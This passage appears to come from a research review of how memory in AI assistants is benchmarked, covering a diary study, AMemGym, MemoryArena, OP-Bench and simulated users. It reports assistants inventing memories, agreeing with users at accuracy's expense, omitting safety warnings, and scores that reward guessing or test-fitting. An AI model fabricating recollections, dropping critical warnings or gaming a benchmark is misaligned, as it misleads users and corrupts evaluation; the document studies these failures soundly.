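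In one of these moments, a user planned to relax with the music Luke had recommended. Luke had earlier suggested Bruno Mars for something upbeat and four Japanese artists for relaxing. The model had the full history in its input, but it replied that this sounded like a perfect way to unwind and named none of the artists. When the team asked directly which artists Luke had recommended, the same model with the same input named all five.

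Across the 72 moments, the model with the full history answered 78.8% of the direct questions correctly but mentioned only 7.9% of the same facts in its natural replies. That 71-point gap overstates the failure because, under Luke's instructions, replies should be only one or two sentences long. Each moment has 4.4 questions on average, so a good reply that mentioned one of the facts would score about 23%. The team's own ideal reply in the music example mentions only one artist, Ryuichi Sakamoto.

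A fairer measure is whether the reply shows any memory of the topic, which the team calls natural integration:

| Memory added to the summary | Existing benchmarks | Direct questions about the diary | Replies that showed memory | Satisfaction (standard deviations from the user's average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.7% | 44.9% | 23.6% | +0.02 |
| Top 10% of messages | 40.4% | 53.0% | 25.0% | +0.05 |
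| Top 50% of messages | 65.9% | 72.4% | 25.0% | +0.02 |
| All messages | 70.1% | 78.8% | 22.2% | −0.04 |
| Search over top 10% | 40.6% | 49.2% | 27.8% | +0.04 |
| Search over top 50% | 61.0% | 57.7% | 25.0% | −0.04 |
| Search over all messages | 63.7% | 62.2% | 26.4% | −0.02 |

Extra memory made the model much better at answering questions but did not improve its replies, which depended more on how users worded their messages. It showed memory in 51% of its replies when users asked "do you remember?", but in only 21% when they mentioned something in passing.

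These percentages depend heavily on the judge. The team's judge, GPT-5.4-nano, found signs of memory in about 25% of GPT-4.1-mini's replies, while the larger GPT-5.4 found them in 76% of the same replies. Human annotators also disagreed in a first round, when one accepted 72% of replies and another 23%. Two new annotators who first worked through examples agreed much better (a kappa of 0.57) and accepted about as many replies as GPT-5.4-nano. The same judge marked all seven conditions, so the lack of any trend across them is more informative than the figure of 22%.

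Web search shows a similar pattern. Pruthi (2026), in *BlindToChange*, asked AI agents for recommendations where a recent event had ruled out the obvious choice, such as a museum that had temporarily closed. Agents scored up to 27.5 points lower when the request didn't mention the event than when they were asked directly about it. In more than half of the failures, the agent never ran a search that would have checked whether the fact had changed.

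### A better model helped more than a longer history

Sumida and colleagues repeated the test with two stronger models. GPT-5.5's accuracy on direct questions rose from 50.0% with the summary to 82.9% with the full history, while the share of its replies that showed memory fell from 53.4% to 52.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved by a similar amount on direct questions, and between 30% and 37% of its replies showed memory in every condition. Replacing GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-5.5 more than doubled the use of memory, even when both models had only the summary.

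Dedicated memory systems also helped. With GPT-4.1-mini writing the replies, 58.3% showed memory with Mem0 and 56.9% with Letta. Mem0's share was the highest of all the set-ups, yet it answered only 41.5% of the direct questions correctly, so a developer who chose by direct questions would have ranked it last. Perhaps Mem0's short extracted facts are easier to work into a reply than raw messages, but the study doesn't test this. The diary's users never tried either system, so the effect on their satisfaction is unknown.

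The model often found the right fact but left it out of its reply. In another experiment, a first call to the model listed details relevant to the user's remark, and a second call wrote the reply. When the list contained the right details, the reply still left them out in 37 of 48 cases.

A simpler change was to add one line telling the model to mention specific remembered details whenever the user refers to an earlier conversation. With GPT-5.5, this raised the percentage of replies that showed memory to the high 70s or the 80s. But the increase was just as large when the model had only the summary, which usually lacked those details. The team takes this as a sign that the judge is fragile. Optimising for MemUse's own score might therefore reward a developer for replies that only sound as if the assistant remembers.

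### How far the diary study reaches

In sessions where users referred to the past, satisfaction was 0.56 standard deviations higher when Luke's reply showed memory. Accuracy on direct questions had almost no correlation with satisfaction in the same sessions. The first result is tentative because it comes from 48 sessions with 16 users, and Luke's reply showed memory in only 11 of those sessions. One method gives a 95% interval of 0.12 to 0.98, but another gives −0.07 to 1.19, which includes zero. Success was also not randomly assigned, so an easy, pleasant conversation might have produced both a good reply and a high rating.

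Those 48 sessions are under 4% of the 1,270 in the satisfaction analysis. Suppose the whole difference of 0.56 were caused by memory, and Luke went from using memory in none of these sessions to using it in all of them. The average rating over all sessions would still rise by only

0.56 × 48 / 1,270 = 0.02 standard deviations,

far too little for the study to detect. Flat average satisfaction is therefore compatible with users caring a great deal about memory when it comes up. The true share of such sessions is probably higher than 4%, since the team's search caught only explicit references to the past.

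Every condition included the summary, so the study measures the value of memory beyond a summary. An assistant with no memory at all might have done worse. Because the condition changed from session to session, users had no chance to learn that they could rely on a better memory. The 40 users, 37 of them women, were paid to keep a diary. Someone who uses an assistant for work may need exact details far more often.

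Nobody in this study optimised Luke for a benchmark, and the rise from 19.7% to 70.1% was a real gain in recall that came from giving the model more of the past. The study is therefore evidence that accuracy on direct questions is a weak proxy for satisfaction, rather than evidence of Goodhart's law.

### When guessing pays

Optimising for a score could also do harm if the score rewards behaviour that users don't want, and guessing is the clearest example. Developers usually leave out LoCoMo's adversarial questions, so a system gets nothing for admitting it doesn't know an answer but will sometimes be right if it guesses.

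A hypothetical system answers 1,240 of the 1,540 usual questions correctly and finds nothing useful for the other 300. If it guesses on those 300, one guess in five is right. It also finds nothing for any of the 446 adversarial questions, where the correct response is to admit ignorance, and it cannot tell the two kinds of question apart.

| Questions scored | Score if it guesses | Score if it admits ignorance |
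|---|---|---|
| The usual 1,540 | 84.4% | 80.5% |
| All 1,986 | 65.5% | 84.9% |

On the usual questions, guessing adds four points. With the adversarial questions included, it costs 19. In general, guessing raises the score when

chance that a guess is right > unanswerable questions / answerable questions the system missed.

If a test has no unanswerable questions, the right-hand side is zero and any guess is worth making. LongMemEval has 30 questions with a false premise. If a system misses 60 of the other 470, guessing raises its score only when more than half of its guesses on those 60 are right. If it misses 200, more than 15% need to be right. The same 30 questions therefore discourage guessing much more in a good system than in a poor one.

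For a user, a wrong memory can do more harm than a missing one. If one guess in five is right, guessing helps the user on average only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than a quarter of the benefit from a right one. That might be true for the name of a film, but it is unlikely to be true for an allergy.

Assistants sometimes invent memories. When Luke had the full history, 17 of its 72 replies contained invented recollections, and it admitted to not remembering in only two. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested the problem more directly by asking models about plausible events that the user had never mentioned. On a scale where 100 means the model always resists the false memory, GPT-4o-mini scored 68 without a memory system and between 22 and 27 with one. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 26 without one and between 14 and 17 with one.

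The calculation shows that a developer who selects systems by the usual LoCoMo score has a reason to prefer one that guesses. The results don't show that benchmarks taught these models to guess. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini are general models, and a model with no stored memories can easily resist a false one because it knows nothing about the user. How many systems have become worse through this kind of selection is unknown.

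### Memories used where they don't belong

A system can also recall a true fact and use it badly. OP-Bench calls this over-personalisation and divides it into three kinds: bringing personal details into unrelated answers, agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy, and giving nearly the same personalised answer to different questions. In one of its tests, a user who often talks about cooking asks about the difference between HTTP and HTTPS, two protocols for loading web pages, and a good answer doesn't mention cooking.

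The benchmark has 1,700 such questions, based on LoCoMo's conversations. Adding a memory system lowered models' scores by between 26% and 61%. Part of this drop is inevitable, because a model that knows nothing about a user can't mention their cooking. Comparing memory systems with each other is more useful. On questions unrelated to anything in the user's profile, GPT-4o-mini scored 78 out of 100 for leaving out personal details when it used plain search. It scored 43 with MemOS and 38 with MemU, which organise memories in more elaborate ways.

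MemOS had the highest LoCoMo score in the study, at 77.9%, while plain search scored 48.7%. Higher LoCoMo scores went with more over-personalisation, but this comparison includes only three systems. The fourth, Mem0, scored 6.1% on LoCoMo, far below any other published score for it, so something probably went wrong in its set-up.

The systems kept retrieving memories even when none was relevant, and the models gave the retrieved text more than twice as much attention as the user's question, after adjusting for length. LoCoMo would not penalise constant retrieval, because every scored question is about the past. Neither LoCoMo nor LongMemEval has questions that reward an assistant for not using a memory that is true and looks relevant.

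Newer models may handle this better than GPT-4o-mini and the other old models that OP-Bench tested. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated 50 well-known experiments on 20 models released up to September 2026 and found that 44% of the effects had largely disappeared, including six of the eleven that concerned sycophancy or deception. But the tendency to adjust praise to what the user prefers was one of the few effects that had grown stronger.

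Interviews suggest that users notice misplaced memories. Guo, He and Quan (2026), in *Before Bringing It Up*, interviewed 14 users of AI companions and drew their main findings from the last eight interviews. One woman was happily singing karaoke when her companion asked whether she was okay, because she had been in a low mood two days before. It also brought up a cold from weeks earlier. Another user wanted an iced drink to cool down, but the companion said not to have anything cold. "He does not respect my current choice," the user complained. A third user's companion treated its user as introverted in every situation.

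The interviewees also disliked being forgotten. One praised a companion for asking whether her latest batch of jasmine had dried, and another had to repeat instructions for a task. An assistant that never mentioned the past would also fail these users. Eight interviews are too few to show how common either complaint is. Guo and colleagues also wrote a prompt that makes a model check each memory before using it. Two language models preferred the resulting replies overall, but no users judged them.

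In the diary study, Luke sometimes raised an earlier topic without any cue, and users took it up in only 19 of 64 cases. In the eight cases where the remark was badly timed, ratings were about half a standard deviation below the user's average. Well-timed reminders had no clear benefit. However, eight cases are very few, and a session that was already going badly could explain both the bad timing and the low rating.

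### A stored preference can remove a warning

Misused memory may also do harm the user never sees. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested this with 100 everyday scenarios, written by Claude Opus 5.5, in which a safe or sensible decision depends on facts the user doesn't ask about. In one, a user with an attached garage asks where to put a generator out of the rain, and the answer needs a warning about carbon monoxide. Cahyono kept each scenario the same and varied the assistant's stored memories of the user.

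One added memory, "Prefers short, simple answers", made all five models omit critical information more often:

| Model | Answers missing critical information, neutral memory | With the stored preference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% |

Between 78% and 96% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. Short answers can avoid this problem. On the generator question, Gemini gave the advice to keep the machine at a distance in 23 words.

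The preference also led models to make personal choices for the user. Asked whether to take a train or a plane to Edinburgh with two young children, Gemini recommended the train without explaining the trade-off. It did this 38% of the time on questions where the answer depends on the user's priorities. With neutral memory, no model did so more than 3% of the time.

Preferences the models inferred had a weaker effect. In an unrelated chat, the user mentioned getting anxious and being hopeless with numbers and forms. The models usually saved this as a general trait, and four of the five later left out critical information 5 to 14 points more often than with neutral memory. Some of that increase came from having an earlier chat at all. Compared with the same chat without the remark, only DeepSeek showed a clear increase.

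Cahyono counted an item as missing only if two language-model judges both found it absent, so the figures are conservative. But the scenarios are artificial, and only one person reviewed them. A recall question would not detect these omissions, because an assistant asked what kind of answers this user prefers would say "short and simple" and get full marks.

### From measured faults to the effects of tuning

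Researchers have measured invented memories, misplaced personal details and missing warnings, mostly in artificial tests. None of these studies compared a system before and after tuning on a memory benchmark. The claim that tuning makes these faults worse is inferred from how the benchmarks are scored. LoCoMo's usual score rewards guessing, and neither main benchmark penalises overuse of memories.

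The closest to direct evidence comes from the OP-Bench team, who tried to reduce over-personalisation with five ways of filtering or condensing memories before the model saw them. With GPT-4o-mini, three of the methods raised OP-Bench scores by up to 20% but often lowered LoCoMo scores, by up to 8.5%. The other two left LoCoMo scores about the same and raised OP-Bench scores by at most 6.7%. A hypothetical developer who kept only the changes that raised the LoCoMo score would therefore tend to reject the more effective fixes.

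To test the claim directly, a company could tune a system on LoCoMo and randomly give users either the tuned version or the earlier one. Ratings from sessions in which users refer to earlier conversations would be a more sensitive measure than average satisfaction, because most sessions in the diary study never touched on the past. At the diary study's rate of about 4%, collecting 1,000 such ratings would take roughly 26,000 sessions, which is feasible for a widely used assistant but not for most university groups. Each user should also keep the same version for weeks, to have time to find out whether they can trust its memory.

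## Do interactive tests rank memory systems more faithfully than fixed transcripts?

Suppose two assistants hear the June remark about fish in the middle of a request for a packing list. One just writes the list. The other also asks whether the user has stopped being vegetarian, and the user explains that they now eat fish but still avoid meat and dairy. In September the second assistant has the easier job, because its own question led the user to state plainly what they had only mentioned in passing.

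An assistant's replies also add to what it has to remember. If it recommends a restaurant, the user may ask about it later, and if it writes three paragraphs where one would do, the user's remarks become harder to find. A fixed transcript removes these effects. In LongMemEval, every system reads the same replies, which another model wrote, and in LoCoMo there is no assistant. Using the same transcript keeps the test inexpensive and identical for every system, but the system that scores highest may not be the one that remembers best when it writes its own replies.

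A faithful test would rank memory systems as real users would, but nobody has ranked them that way. The diary study came closest, but its users rated all seven set-ups about the same. Researchers have instead compared interactive tests with fixed transcripts, which can show that the two rankings differ but not which one is right.

### How AMemGym builds a user

Cheng, Ru and colleagues (2026), in *AMemGym*, made the most direct comparison. They prepare each simulated user by working backwards from the questions that the user will ask:

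1. They draw a profile from a public collection of 100,000 invented people.
2. GPT-4.1 writes ten questions that this person might ask an assistant again and again, and lists the personal information that a good answer depends on. One user wants ideas for a monthly bridge gathering, and the right advice depends on the size of the group and the guests' ages.
3. Each piece of information becomes a state variable with a few permitted values. The bridge guests may be mostly over 50, for example, or a mix that includes young adults.
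4. The model plans how these values change over ten periods and invents life events to explain the changes.
5. It writes an opening message for each event, which asks for help with something and implies the new values without listing them. A language model then tries to recover the values from the message, and unclear messages go back for rewriting.
6. It writes a different answer for every combination of values, which turns each question into a multiple-choice test with four to seven options.

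GPT-4.1 then plays the user. It opens every session with a prepared message, so that all assistants receive the same facts, and improvises the rest in response to the assistant. After each period the assistant answers all ten questions again, and the correct answers change as the user's life changes. In one published example, the bridge guests had become a mix of ages, but the assistant's memory still recorded them as mostly over 50, and the assistant picked the wrong activity. With 20 users, ten questions and 11 rounds of questioning, each system gives 2,200 answers.

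Plain accuracy would partly reflect how well the underlying model reasons, so the team also calculates a normalised score:

memory score = (accuracy − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy with perfect memory − accuracy of guessing)

To find the accuracy with perfect memory, they put the user's current details in the prompt. For GPT-4.1-mini, the published scores imply about 23% for guessing and 91% for perfect memory. Mem0 running on that model answered 43.0% of questions correctly, which gives

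(0.43 − 0.23) / (0.91 − 0.23) = 0.29.

Mem0 therefore delivered about 30% of the improvement that perfect memory would bring. A-Mem delivered 22%.

The benchmark also sorts wrong answers by cause. In every period, the team asks the assistant directly for the value of each state variable. If the assistant correctly reports every value a question needs but still picks the wrong option, the error is a failure of use. If it can't correctly report a value, the team looks back at the check nearest to the point where the user revealed it. The error is a write failure if the assistant was already wrong at that check, and a read failure if it was right then but has since lost the value.

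These labels are useful but not entirely accurate. Changing how many stored entries a system retrieves mostly changed the "write" failures, although it should have little effect on what the system stored. Some of those failures were probably searches that missed a fact the system had just saved.

### The same systems on fixed transcripts

For the comparison, each system read conversations that GPT-4.1 had held with the same 20 users, then answered the same questions. Ten set-ups took part, all running on GPT-4.1-mini. Seven of them extract memories into an external store with Mem0's open-source software and differ only in three settings:

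| Set-up | Messages between updates | Recent messages kept in view | Entries retrieved | Interactive score (rank) | Fixed-transcript score (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted memories | 2 | 4 | 30 | 0.291 (1) | 0.253 (4) |
| Extracted memories | 2 | 8 | 30 | 0.278 (2) | 0.271 (2) |
| Extracted memories | 2 | 4 | 10 | 0.275 (3) | 0.273 (1) |
| Extracted memories | 4 | 4 | 30 | 0.262 (4) | 0.229 (7) |
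| Extracted memories | 2 | 0 | 30 | 0.261 (5) | 0.262 (3) |
| Extracted memories | 2 | 4 | 50 | 0.251 (6) | 0.248 (5) |
| Extracted memories | 8 | 4 | 30 | 0.233 (7) | 0.221 (8) |
| Plain search (RAG) | 2 | 4 | 30 | 0.227 (8) | 0.241 (6) |
| Full context | – | – | – | 0.203 (9) | 0.198 (10) |
| Notes kept in the prompt | – | – | – | 0.172 (10) | 0.199 (9) |

The best set-up in the interactive test came fourth on fixed transcripts. A developer who relied on the fixed transcripts would have chosen the set-up that retrieves ten entries, which scored 0.275 in the interactive test. That is 0.016 below the best set-up, or about one percentage point of accuracy.

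Interactive tests and fixed transcripts agree on most of the larger choices. They rank 36 of the 45 pairs of set-ups in the same order. In both modes, updating the memory more often helps. All seven set-ups with extracted memories beat plain search interactively, and five of them also beat it on fixed transcripts. The two modes disagree more on finer settings. With the other settings equal, keeping four recent messages in view scored best of the three options tested interactively and worst on fixed transcripts. Fixed transcripts are therefore most likely to mislead developers late in a project, when they adjust settings like these.

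The ranking of the eight models without a memory system barely changed. The main exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which fell from third place to fifth as its score dropped from 0.269 to 0.204. GPT-4.1 scored 0.244 in both modes, but its result can't be used to compare them because the fixed transcripts were its own conversations.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that memory systems are more sensitive because what they store depends on how their own conversations go. But GPT-4.1 wrote the replies in the fixed transcripts, whereas the ten set-ups normally use the smaller GPT-4.1-mini to reply, so some of the changes in rank may come from reading a stronger model's replies. Transcripts from a different set-up that also runs on GPT-4.1-mini would have separated the two explanations.

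### Are the differences larger than the noise?

The team ran four plain models five times each, and the standard deviation of the memory score ranged from 0.003 to 0.010. They report no repeat runs for memory systems, although what appears to be the same Mem0 set-up scores 0.291 in one of their tables and 0.296 in another. If memory systems vary about as much as plain models, the leader's fall of 0.038 is too large to be variation between runs. Some fall was likely anyway, because the leader was the best of ten and had probably had a lucky run. The loss of 0.016 could more easily be variation between runs, because if the standard deviation for single runs were 0.010, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of 0.014.

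Repeat runs use the same 20 users, however, and another 20 might favour another set-up. Even if all 2,200 answers were independent, the standard error of a memory score near 0.29 would be

√(0.43 × 0.57 / 2,200) / 0.68 = 0.016,

which happens to equal the cost of choosing the wrong set-up. The answers are not independent, because each question comes up 11 times, so the true error is probably larger. Part of it cancels when two set-ups face the same users, and results for each user would show how much. Without them, it is reasonable to believe that the two modes gave different results for these 20 people, but not that the winning settings would win again.

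Flash-Lite's fall is the best supported of these results. It averaged 0.258 over five interactive runs, rather than 0.269, which still leaves a gap of 0.054.

A larger sample would be affordable. A new user costs about $0.40 to generate and $0.17 to simulate with GPT-4.1. The main expense is running the assistant under test, at about $13 per user for GPT-4.1, so 200 users would cost around $2,700 for a model of that price.

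### Two meanings of "reuse bias"

Cheng and colleagues write that fixed transcripts introduce "reuse bias". The term comes from Ying, Hao and colleagues (2022), in *On the Reuse Bias in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, where it means something else. In off-policy reinforcement learning, a program learns from stored records of earlier attempts, which other versions of the program usually made. It can also use those records to estimate how well its new policy, or way of acting, would do. The reuse bias is the average error of that estimate when the program has optimised the policy on the same records:

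reuse bias = average of (estimated performance on the stored records − true performance)

The standard estimate of a new policy's performance reweights each record by how likely that policy would have been to produce it, which makes the estimate unbiased if the policy was chosen without looking at the records. Ying and colleagues prove that the bias cannot be negative when a program picks the policy that scores best on the records. Under mild conditions, even one small step of optimisation makes the bias positive. They also construct cases in which the estimate is arbitrarily high while true performance is close to zero.

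Reuse bias is the same problem as a memory developer selecting a system that scored well partly by luck. The AMemGym comparison doesn't measure it, because nobody tuned the ten set-ups on the fixed transcripts before scoring them there. The scores don't fit reuse bias either. It would make scores on the fixed transcripts too high, but of the 17 different systems, ten scored lower there than in the interactive test, six scored higher and one scored the same.

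The experiment shows a mismatch between the conversations a system reads in the test and the ones it would have held itself. A fixed transcript has this mismatch from the day of its release, before anyone optimises for it, so the mismatch is not an instance of Goodhart's law. Making a test interactive removes the mismatch but not the bias from reusing the same test. If a developer tries fifty prompts on AMemGym's 20 users and publishes the best result, luck inflates the score as much as it would on LongMemEval.

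### An assistant that studies for the test

AMemGym's self-improvement experiment has this weakness. The team took the weakest of the ten set-ups, which keeps notes in the prompt, and let a language model repeatedly rewrite the set-up's instructions about what to remember. In one condition, the model saw the evaluation questions. In another, it also saw the assistant's answers, the correct answers and the user details that had changed.

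| Feedback | Memory score | Write failures | Read failures | Failures of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.172 | 29.3% | 24.2% | 11.8% |
| Questions only | 0.197 | 29.1% | 23.5% | 11.0% |
| Questions, answers and changed details | 0.197 | 26.3% | 23.7% | 13.6% |

The three failure rates and the share of correct answers add up to 100%, which means accuracy rose from 34.7% to 36.4% in both cases. Knowing the questions was enough to produce this gain. Seeing the correct answers reduced write failures but increased failures of use, so it didn't raise accuracy any further.

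Cheng and colleagues report no score on users whose questions the rewriting model had not seen. The new instructions also show signs of fitting to the test, such as mentions of "choir logistics" and "themed watch parties" and, as the team notes, names of state variables. A fairer experiment would rewrite the instructions using ten of the users and test them on the other ten.

Some of this adaptation might be desirable in a real product. If someone asks every month about bridge evenings, an assistant should learn to keep track of the guests. But that justifies adapting instructions to one person, and the resulting gain would not show that the assistant had become better at remembering things for anyone else.

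### When memory has to guide an action

*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests memory through what an agent does, whereas AMemGym tests it by asking questions. The benchmark has 701 tasks that average about seven steps each. Every step is a new session, connected to the earlier ones only by memory. In a shopping task, the agent might buy a 75-inch television and later have to choose a stand wide enough for it. In a travel task, it plans a trip for one person, then adds others whose requests depend on earlier travellers' plans, such as dinner with Rebecca on the second day or a hotel rated two levels above hers. Waseem and colleagues took the shopping tasks described earlier from this benchmark.

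In MemoryArena, the methods' average success rates across five kinds of task ranged from 9% to 20%, and on group travel every method's rate rounded to zero. MemoryArena presents this as a gap in existing tests, because agents that score close to the maximum on LoCoMo do poorly on its tasks. However, the main paper gives no LoCoMo scores for these agents, so readers cannot compare the same agent on both tests. An agent with its full history in the prompt and no memory system to tune succeeded 16% of the time, so most of the low scores reflect how hard the tasks are.

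The ranking of the methods matters more for choosing a test. Plain embedding search came first with 20%, ahead of Letta at 14% and Mem0 at 13%. In *Memory Tax*, He, Zhoubian and colleagues also found that plain search usually beat memory systems on existing benchmarks, so tasks like these aren't needed to show that result.

Plain search's lead over Mem0 is also fragile. The average gives each kind of task equal weight, although there are 270 travel tasks and only 20 physics tasks. Plain search solved ten of the physics tasks and Mem0 solved five, and that difference accounts for five of the roughly six points in the lead.

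The peer reviews on the conference listing for *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (2026) raise related objections. One reviewer argued that a failure presented as a memory problem was really a failed search. The team replied that information a system cannot find is of no use to it, which is fair if the aim is to rank whole products. Another possible objection is that an early mistake causes later ones, since an agent that buys the wrong television will also buy the wrong stand. The team ran a further experiment in which they inserted the correct earlier outcomes. In its decision, the conference accepted that this ruled out such chains of errors as the main cause of failure, but acknowledged that the mathematics and physics sets are small.

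A test this hard may fail to rank weaker systems. When *Harness the Memory* (2026) repeated the travel tasks with the small model Qwen3-8B, every method scored between 2.6% and 4.0%, even with partial credit for each constraint a plan satisfied. LoCoMo has the opposite problem, because the leading products all score near the top of the scale.

### Questions about the agent's own history

In *EMemBench*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) have an agent play a game and then question it about what happened. The games are 15 text adventures and Crafter, a survival game with pictures. A program uses the game's log to generate about 80 questions, such as which direction the nearest lake was in at step 103. It also computes the answers from the log, which avoids the errors that hand-written reference answers can contain.

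The best overall accuracy was 51.9% on text games and 43.8% on Crafter. People who had played the text games answered 23.2% of the questions correctly from memory and 65.6% when they could consult the log. Many questions therefore test record-keeping that people could not do from memory and that few users would ask for.

The benchmark also has a fixed mode, in which every method answers questions about recordings of GPT-4.1 playing each text game once. With GPT-5.1, putting the history in the prompt did relatively better on these recordings, while two memory systems, LangMem and A-Mem, did relatively better on games they had played themselves. The pattern is weaker in AMemGym, where six of the seven set-ups with extracted memories scored lower on fixed transcripts than in interactive tests, but the set-up that keeps notes in the prompt scored higher. Fixed transcripts may therefore slightly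 undervalue systems that select what to store as they go.

The drawback of letting each agent make its own history is that the agents no longer take the same test. With Mem0, average accuracy was 44% for games that ended early and 29% for those that reached the limit of 200 steps. An agent that dies quickly has less to remember and gets easier questions. EMemBench offers a setting that limits questions to an early part of the game, such as the first 50 steps. This removes the advantage of a short game, but what happens in those steps still differs between agents.

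Some of the scores are also too close to rank, given how much they vary by chance. GPT-5.1's accuracy on text games had a standard deviation of 3.6 points across random seeds, while its scores with A-Mem, with LangMem and with no memory system all lay between 48.8% and 49.9%.

The team also compared their results with LoCoMo and LongMemEval. A-Mem was the best method both on LongMemEval, a fixed test, and on the text games with Qwen3-32B. Compared with having the history in the prompt, memory systems raised accuracy on questions about time by 17 to 35 points on LoCoMo but lowered it by 7 to 14 points on the games. The team takes this as evidence that fixed and self-made histories test different aspects of memory. However, the questions also differ. Those in LoCoMo are about when events in a conversation took place, while those in the games are about the exact order of hundreds of small actions.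 A system that summarises will blur that order whoever produced the history.

Since each history is new, no model can have memorised the answers. The question templates stay the same, though, and the team acknowledges that models could learn those.

### A simulated user is also a fixed target

In *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026) warn that "static benchmarks can be memorized; interactive benchmarks can be policy-gamed". A system can learn a simulated user's habits much as it can learn the format of a reference answer.

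AMemGym's published prompts show how this could happen. After the opening message, the simulated user must not reveal any detail that the benchmark tracks, so everything the questions depend on arrives in the first message of a session. A developer could make a memory system store only that message without losing anything the test measures. Real users often mention important details later in a conversation. There is no sign that anyone has used this shortcut, but a developer who studied where the stored facts came from would soon notice it.

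The same rule means that AMemGym cannot reward the assistant that asked a good question about fish, because the simulated user would decline to answer a question about a tracked detail. An assistant's replies can still clutter its memory or change the topic, but they cannot draw out the facts it will need. AMemGym is therefore only partly interactive by the standard of Xuan and colleagues, who call a test interactive if a system's behaviour affects what it encounters next in a way that matters for the evaluation.

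Simulated users also tend to be easier to deal with than people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and compared them with 31 simulated users on the same 165 tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of cases with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. People wrote very short messages in 29% of their turns, compared with 1% for GPT-4o, and were polite in 15%, compared with 49%. The simulated users gave more details at once and complained less when something went wrong.

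AMemGym's opening messages probably make the test easier in a similar way, because each one has passed a check that a language model can recover the facts from it. Real users' messages aren't screened this way, so the benchmark may understate how often a memory system fails to store a fact.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that the choice of simulator also affects the results. The same agent succeeded on 67.0% of τ-bench's retail tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 playing the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. They then gave real people 18 of these tasks, chosen so that simulated customers succeeded half the time on average. Speakers of Standard American English succeeded 50.6% of the time, but speakers of African American Vernacular English succeeded only 39.4% of the time. A simulator can therefore be accurate for one group and too optimistic for another.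 They also found that simulated users made the hardest tasks look too hard. Part of this is a selection effect, because the hardest tasks were defined as those on which the simulated customer had failed all five times.

An error that raises every system's score by the same amount would leave the ranking intact. Neither of these studies tests this, because each used one agent for its main comparison. Others have compared rankings or ratings outside memory research, with fairly encouraging results:

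- In *SimulatorArena* (2025), simulated users with detailed profiles rated assistants for maths tutoring and document writing. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.7 with people's.
- *EIBench* (2026), a test of how models handle emotional conversations, found correlations of 0.82 and 0.70 between human rankings and those from two simulators. Each simulator favoured its own model.
- *PRISM-X* (2026) found correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 between simulated and human preferences for models overall, but simulated users predicted individual people's choices less well than those people's own repeated choices did.
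- *AutoSim* (2026) ranked 12 conversational search systems and compared the result with the official ranking. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.66, with a 95% interval from 0.30 to 0.90.

The interactive and fixed rankings of AMemGym's ten set-ups have a tau of 0.60. If simulated users reproduced the true ranking of memory systems about as well as AutoSim reproduced its official one, they could introduce as much error as the fixed transcripts they replaced. No one has yet ruled this out, but it is only a possibility, because the AutoSim and AMemGym figures come from different fields and small samples.

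The bias that *EIBench* found towards a simulator's own model is a particular concern when one model has several roles. In *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), an interactive benchmark of whether assistants remember how a user likes to work with them, Gemini 3.8 Flash plays all four users and judges the results.

Cheng and colleagues have some good replies to these worries. Two experts from their team checked 200 opening messages and gave them an average score of 99.1% for conveying the intended facts. They also checked 40 conversations for contradictions between users' later remarks and their stated circumstances, and found almost none (a consistency score of 99.2%). On 100 questions, the benchmark's answers matched one expert's 96% of the time and the other's 94%, while the experts matched each other 92% of the time. The benchmark's answer key is much more accurate than LoCoMo's. Scores also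 changed little when DeepSeek-V3 replaced GPT-4.1 as the simulated user.

These checks establish that the test is internally sound, but not that its users behave like people. The change of model also kept the prepared opening messages, which carry all the tracked facts. Realistic-looking conversations wouldn't be enough either. In *SWE-Together* (2026), annotators shown pairs of coding sessions mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, close to chance. But with Zhou and colleagues' customers, small habits such as giving every detail at once can change whether the agent succeeds, so behaviour needs a separate check. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini about such differences, some of its habits became more human, but its overall match with people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

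Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the agents rank in the same order. This check would be slow for memory systems, because a person needs weeks to build up enough history to test them, compared with ten minutes for a task like returning a pair of shoes.

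## How can inflated scores be detected and limited when a test is reused?

Developers can overfit to interactive benchmarks too, so anyone who reuses a test of either kind needs to find out how far tuning has inflated its scores, and to limit the damage. The available checks are sensitive to different kinds of inflation:

| Check | Can reveal | Cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh questions written to the same recipe | Luck in selection, memorised answers | Gains that depend on the question types or the judge |
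| Reworded questions or altered facts | Memorised answers | Most luck in selection |
| No-memory baseline | Questions a model can answer from its training data or by guessing | Answers it recalls only after seeing part of the conversation |
| Full-context baseline | Gains from the answering model and its prompt | Tuning of what the system stores or retrieves |
| Wrong answers given to the judge | How much a lenient judge could add to a score | Whether a particular system has benefited |
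| Contamination probe | Test questions in a model's training data | How far they raised the score |

### Fresh questions from the same recipe

The best-known check of this kind for language models is GSM1k, a replica of the school arithmetic benchmark GSM8k. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had annotators read three GSM8k problems of a given difficulty and write new ones that took the same number of steps, without help from language models. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem on which the answers differed, which left 1,419 of 2,108. A quality review and a final selection to match the size of GSM8k's answers reduced the set to 1,205.

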